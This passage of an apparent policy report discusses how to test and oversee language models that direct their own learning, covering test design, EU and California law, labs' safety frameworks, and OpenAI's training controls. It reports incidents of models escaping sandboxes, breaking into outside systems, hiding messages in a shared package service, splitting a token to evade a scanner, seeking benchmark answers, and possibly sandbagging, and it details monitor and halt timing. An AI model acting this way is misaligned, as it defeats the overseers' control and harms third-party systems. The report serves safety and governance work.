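| Goal | Which of ten skills in the language to improve | A skill drawn at random |
| Tasks | Which exercises to practise | Exercises drawn at random |
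| Grading | Whether each practice attempt was right | The true answers |
| Training method | Which algorithm and settings to use | The testers' fixed method |
| Stopping point | When to stop within the budget | Using the whole budget |

The testers control the hidden test throughout. When the model picks the goal, the test should cover all ten skills, with weights fixed in advance. Otherwise the model could get a high score by picking the easiest skill, like the players in Molinaro and colleagues' potion game who kept repeating a recipe they had already solved.

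A test in which the model grades its own work needs a long run. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* reports that training on a model's own judgments improves performance at first, but that performance then levels off below what training on true answers achieves. A short test could miss most of that difference.

The decisions also affect one another. Yu, Mou and colleagues point out that a proposer can't judge how hard its tasks are without a reliable measure of success, so its tasks may swing between trivial and impossible. A model might choose exercises well when a program marks them but badly when it marks its own work. Changing one decision at a time would miss this, so the test needs a final version in which the model makes all five. That makes seven versions, compared with 32 for every combination. If the final version gains much less than expected from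 the five separate results, the decisions are interfering with one another.

### Luck, leaks and cost

Training the same model twice can give quite different results. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu and colleagues measured how many problems a model lost for each one it gained. For majority-vote training, this ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across runs, so the method appeared to do more good than harm in one run but not in another. They recommend at least three runs of each method. They also found that counting problems gained and lost has about a tenth of the statistical power of average accuracy, so average accuracy should be the main result here.

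The number of runs determines how small a choice effect the test can detect. The usual rule of thumb, with the same 80% chance of finding a real effect as in the refusal tests, gives:

smallest reliable choice effect ≈ 2.8 × s × √(2 / runs per condition)

Here s is the standard deviation between runs. It was about 3.5 points in Xu and colleagues' three runs of majority-vote training, which gives:

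| Runs per condition | Smallest reliable choice effect |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points |
| 98 | 1.4 points |

Three runs would be enough to detect Model B's effect of 12 points, though the rule slightly underestimates the runs needed when the number is this small. For Model A, three runs would not rule out a real effect of several points. An effect as small as the one in Absolute Zero would take nearly a hundred runs per condition to confirm.

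Leaked test questions could also spoil the result. Xu and colleagues checked by identifier and by text that none of their practice problems appeared in the tests, and used a 2026 competition held after the model's training data ended. An invented language makes leaks less likely, but an agent with internet access or a poorly secured computer might still find the answers. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August 2026 to look for a benchmark's answers online. Testers should therefore generate the hidden test after training and keep it on a separate system. A model might also deliberately choose poor exercises to hide its ability, so a low choice effect would not prove that the model lacks it.

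The controls can be inexpensive. Xu and colleagues spent $282 on repeated runs, $88 on making the test large enough, $27 on the frozen control and $2 on a larger refusal test. Their other three checks only reanalysed existing data. But that study made small updates to an 8-billion-parameter model. The proposed test has four trained conditions, so ten runs of each would make 40. At CompassPlay's average of 95 GPU-hours per run, those runs would take 3,800 GPU-hours. If each run instead used 32 GPUs for at least 48 hours, as in SOAR, they would take more than 61,000 GPU-hours. These figures don't include the foresight score or the other four decisions. A developer could start with three runs per condition and add more only if the first results were close to a level that would change its plans.

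### Would results from small models carry over?

Testing a small model would save a lot of money, but the result may not carry over to a leading model. The effect of model size has varied across studies. SPADE's advantage over fixed environments grew with model size, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma came much closer than a 4-billion-parameter one to matching the results of training on true answers. But the advantage of Absolute Zero's larger coder models came only from mathematics, and Zeng, Assis and Wang found that stronger models weren't consistently better at predicting their own behaviour.

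Size also affects how easily a model regains withheld knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that larger models needed fewer fine-tuning examples to recover it, relative to the compute used to train them originally. By this measure, a safeguard that looks strong in a small model could therefore be weaker in a large one.

Testers could use less compute by having a leading model choose exercises for a small learner, as Pappalardo and colleagues did with Gemini and a small game-playing network. This would test whether the leading model can teach, but what helps the small learner would differ from what helps the leading model itself. It would be better to run the full test on several sizes of one model family, to see whether the choice effect grows with size. The developer could then run only the self-chosen and random conditions on its largest model, training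 a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If the choice effect rose steadily with size, a near-zero result on the smallest model would not be a reason to skip testing the largest.

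## What oversight self-directed learning would need

A developer that measured a model's choice effect would still have to decide how to respond. Existing rules would help only a little, because most concern what a model can do or how much it speeds up AI research. Some are law, and others are voluntary commitments that companies can change. Most safeguards suited to a self-directed learner are only proposals.

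### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to naming self-directed learning. Under the Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" have extra duties to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's autonomy, its tools and its adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks.

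A strong result on a test of self-directed learning could therefore help bring a small model under these duties. It would change little for the largest models, which the compute rule already covers. The annex doesn't distinguish between learning quickly from any exercises and being good at finding the right ones, and it doesn't require anyone to test for either.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter lists learning new tasks and self-improvement among the abilities to consider when identifying risks. It also calls for lighter evaluations at trigger points, which a company may define by training compute. A company could use this provision to retest a self-directed learner at set intervals.

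California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risks of using models inside the company. This matters here because self-directed training would normally happen before release. But each developer sets its own thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the Californian and European laws. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices fit those laws, but still defines the most serious risks in its older, voluntary framework. The legal requirements for a self-directed learner therefore depend heavily on the frameworks the companies have chosen to write.

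### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Three leading developers have thresholds for AI research. The table paraphrases them from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

| Threshold | What would cross it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
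| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
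| Google DeepMind, automation | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

Choosing practice well would not be enough to cross any of these thresholds. Model B, from the invented example, gained twice as much from exercises it chose as from random ones, but it might be unable to write a working training script. Anthropic's standard for speed is especially demanding. If AI progress normally amounts to a ninefold increase in effective compute each year, doubling its speed would require an 81-fold increase in one year, which is normally two years' progress. A model could become much better at directing its own learning long before progress reached that speed.

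Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. A choice effect could be one such threshold, if large models show one. It would justify only a closer look at a model, because choosing exercises well is just one part of AI research.

Companies' published tests of self-improvement have mostly measured research and engineering skills. OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5 covered tasks such as reproducing research papers, competing in machine learning contests and changing OpenAI's own code. None of these tasks required the model to decide what to practise. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 report without outside evaluators. It also criticises OpenAI for never defining the measures that a Critical model would need.

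OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach its High threshold, and also during development for those that reach Critical. Self-directed practice is part of development, so safeguards that begin at deployment could come too late.

Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, including training data that conflicts with its published principles for its models. It describes such plans as public goals, not hard commitments. Its risk reports, due every three to six months, are more immediately relevant because they must cover certain models used only inside the company, including any that carry out large-scale, fully autonomous research. A large enough programme of self-directed training might count as such research, even if the model were far below the threshold for automated research.

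### OpenAI's training controls

OpenAI has described its controls on training in unusual detail, largely because earlier ones failed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one failure, in which a model built to work alone for long periods had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. But the benchmark's public instructions were to use GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. The training method was good enough that other people used it in later record attempts.

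A much more serious failure followed in July 2026, when OpenAI models in a hacking test got around the controls that kept them offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes how agents that were supposed to be isolated had left one another messages in a shared service for software packages and also used it to reach the internet.

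In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system. Detectors scan the model's internal activity for every token it writes and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the job unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

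These arrangements were next tested on 20 September, when an agent in training used a gap in network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The agent had been working on a training task that involved search, and a self-directed learner that got stuck might well look for the same kind of help.

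OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the system that resulted from these events. The system divides a model's lifecycle into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Training of frontier models takes place offline, behind three barriers: a sandbox, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. OpenAI has groups of its strongest models try to break through them. If a model does reach the internet, the monitoring system alerts the security team and stops the job.

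A central system tracks the research jobs and can halt them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the halt takes effect within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. It acts on the infrastructure that produces the model's output, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The output also stops if Control Room itself goes down.

The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and staff may then take another 30 minutes to investigate. In an unclear case, the job could therefore run for about an hour before the halt begins. The automatic stop avoids most of this delay when a model gets online, but other problems may still require a human decision.

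These controls were designed mainly to stop a model from escaping, stealing data or defeating its safeguards. A model directing its own learning could stay inside its sandbox, obey every access rule and still practise the wrong things.

### A safeguard for each decision

The five decisions suggest safeguards for that problem. No law or company framework described here requires all of them, but most address failures that researchers or companies have already reported.

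People should approve the skill a model will learn and any later change of subject. This would catch a coding agent that switched to practising how to break into computers, but not abilities that a model gains as a side effect of learning the approved skill. The Kimi K3.1 Pro case suggests that allowing a model to get better at coding partly means allowing it to get better at hacking. The approval should therefore also name related skills to test.

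**Tasks.** The system should log every practice task, screen the log automatically, and give people a random sample to read. An obvious objection is that there are too many tasks. Cowsik and colleagues' proposer wrote about half a million programs. But if the pool is large, the chance of finding a problem depends on how many tasks people read, not on how many there are:

chance of finding at least one bad task = 1 − (1 − share of bad tasks)ⁿ

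Here n is the number of tasks in the sample.

| Share of bad tasks | Reading 300 | Reading 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

The formula assumes that readers recognise a bad task when they see one. Bailey and colleagues' cluttered theorems would have been easy to catch, because a sample of ten would almost certainly have included several. Rare bad tasks are harder to find, and 3,000 tasks is a lot to read, so people would need automatic screening for any that could do damage even in small numbers, though the screening model may consistently miss some kinds of bad task.

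Some problems don't appear in any single task. Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in Absolute Zero's puzzles, but the models trained on them became less safe. A series of harmless exercises could also teach a dangerous skill, so reviewers should look at some complete sequences. OpenAI similarly found that its long-running model could take steps that each looked acceptable but led to an unacceptable result.

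The learner should have no way to change the program that marks its work, and the final test should be on a separate system, because models do look for the answers. OpenAI's long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together when its program ran.

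A grader that the learner can't alter may still be wrong, like the faulty spreadsheet grader that Zeng and colleagues found. People should mark a sample of the work and compare their marks with the grader's. If the model grades its own practice, the system also needs a measure the model doesn't control, because the model's answers can become more consistent with each other while getting much worse, as in one of Xu and colleagues' runs.

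**Training method.** People should limit the learner's compute, tools, network access and storage. Offline training would have stopped PostTrainBench agents from downloading test questions, and tighter control of keys would have stopped the agent that used an access key meant for grading to generate data. But some learners need outside information. OpenSkill's agent got much of its benefit from searching the web, so a safer version would need a stored collection of approved documents.

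A compute limit is less useful against skills that the agent saves as files, because writing and copying files takes very little compute. Shared storage can also connect learners that people meant to keep apart, as the package service did at OpenAI. Each learner should have its own storage, with a record of every file that enters or leaves.

A program outside the model's control should end practice when the budget runs out. It should also pause practice if refusals drop, if the automatic grader's results no longer match hand-marked ones, or if a related skill rises faster than expected. These rules can limit damage but not undo it, so the developer also needs copies of the weights and files saved before the problem began. No monitor catches everything, partly because a model may not write out the reasoning that would reveal a problem.

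American politicians have proposed broader shutdown powers. Stan reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down, while a rival bill would leave that power to companies. California's governor has signed an order telling state officials to advance a kill switch, but this is not a working legal requirement. Experts doubt that one switch would be enough, since a large model may run in many data centres, some outside its developer's control. A switch for a self-directed learner would also have to disable its saved skills, or another agent could keep using them.

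### When to test again

Testing every few months helps if the model changes slowly, but a self-directed learner might do most of its learning in one weekend. Testers could therefore set the interval by the amount of practice:

practice before the next test = (threshold − highest likely current score) / fastest likely gain

Suppose a developer wants to step in before a model reaches 50% on a hacking test. The model scores about 20%, but allowing for noise, its true level could be 25%, which leaves a gap of 25 points. Earlier models gained up to 5 points for every 1,000 random exercises, so the formula calls for another test within 5,000 exercises. If this model learns twice as fast when it chooses its own exercises, as Model B did, the next test should come within 2,500. All these numbers are invented, but they show how a developer could use the choice effect to decide how much sooner to test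 again.

The formula is only as reliable as the estimate of the fastest gain. Progress can jump when a learner masters a skill that makes others possible, as with the pickaxe in Pappalardo and colleagues' game. A cautious developer would test well before the calculated limit and shorten the interval between tests after any sudden rise. The developer would also need a separate calculation for each dangerous skill that the practice might affect.

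Safety behaviour needs its own testing schedule, because it can change while the dangerous skills stay the same. In Liu and colleagues' runs, refusals fell mostly during the first 200 of 500 training steps, so a test at the end would have found the drop long after most of it had happened. Short refusal tests every 50 steps would have given the developer several chances to stop training, although each test would need enough prompts to distinguish a real drop from noise.

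For agents with saved skills, testers should run the model both with and without its files. They should also test an agent when it receives a new file from another agent, even if it hasn't practiced, since AutoGPT gained abilities from Voyager's library immediately. Agents make small changes to their own notes too often for testers to check each one, so testers could wait until a set number had accumulated, unless a change involved a restricted subject.

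The tests also need updating. OpenAI's existing tests missed the long-running model's worst behaviour, so the company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged that the ones they missed were minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first few weeks.

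A replay is a good way to check that a known problem has gone, but it is much less useful for finding new ones. A self-directed learner may also treat the retest as a guide to what to practise, so testers should keep the questions and detailed results from the learner and replace the questions regularly.

### Cost, delay and outside checks

This oversight costs money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as generating the output it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. Monitoring should be a smaller share of the compute for a whole training run, because updating the weights also takes compute. Repeated dangerous capability tests and human reading add to the cost.

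Small experiments need less oversight. A university group that trains a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics could reasonably keep a log, fix the budget and run a refusal test at the end. OpenAI also varies its rules by model. Its August monitoring requirement covers training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its stronger models, and the company has stricter rules for Astra, which may be more dangerous. For self-directed learners, oversight could depend on the model's current abilities, its access to tools and how fast it learns.

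Safeguards also slow research. OpenAI admits that the new security work brought great cost and delays, and many jobs involving Astra remained paused in August while engineers moved them to safer systems. Requiring approval for each goal could cause smaller delays throughout a project, particularly for a learner whose main advantage is changing direction quickly. People could reduce these delays by approving a range of goals in advance and reviewing a new goal only if it falls outside that range.

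Some of the delay would have happened anyway. OpenAI's pauses in August and September both followed containment failures. Controls that worked the first time might have cost less than stopping the company's main training runs, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to confirm this.

Competition is a harder problem, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind one that is less careful. Anthropic gives this as a reason for weakening the link between its policy and a unilateral pause. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The current version separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits Anthropic to delay development as needed if the company has a clear lead in highly capable models.

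OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, instead proposes shared standards under which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each new level of capability before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but that the proposal doesn't settle the threshold or how to pass. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and treats a full safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) as something to work towards. For a self-directed learner, such a case could cover each of the five decisions and state what result would end the run.

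Someone other than the developer would have to check that case, because the developer has a commercial reason to continue. Anthropic promises an outside review when a risk report covers a model past its research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information. OpenAI has started a voluntary pilot for outside evaluators. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Evaluators of a self-directed learner would need at least the practice log, the saved files and several versions of the model from during training, because they can't tell from the finished model what it chose to practise.
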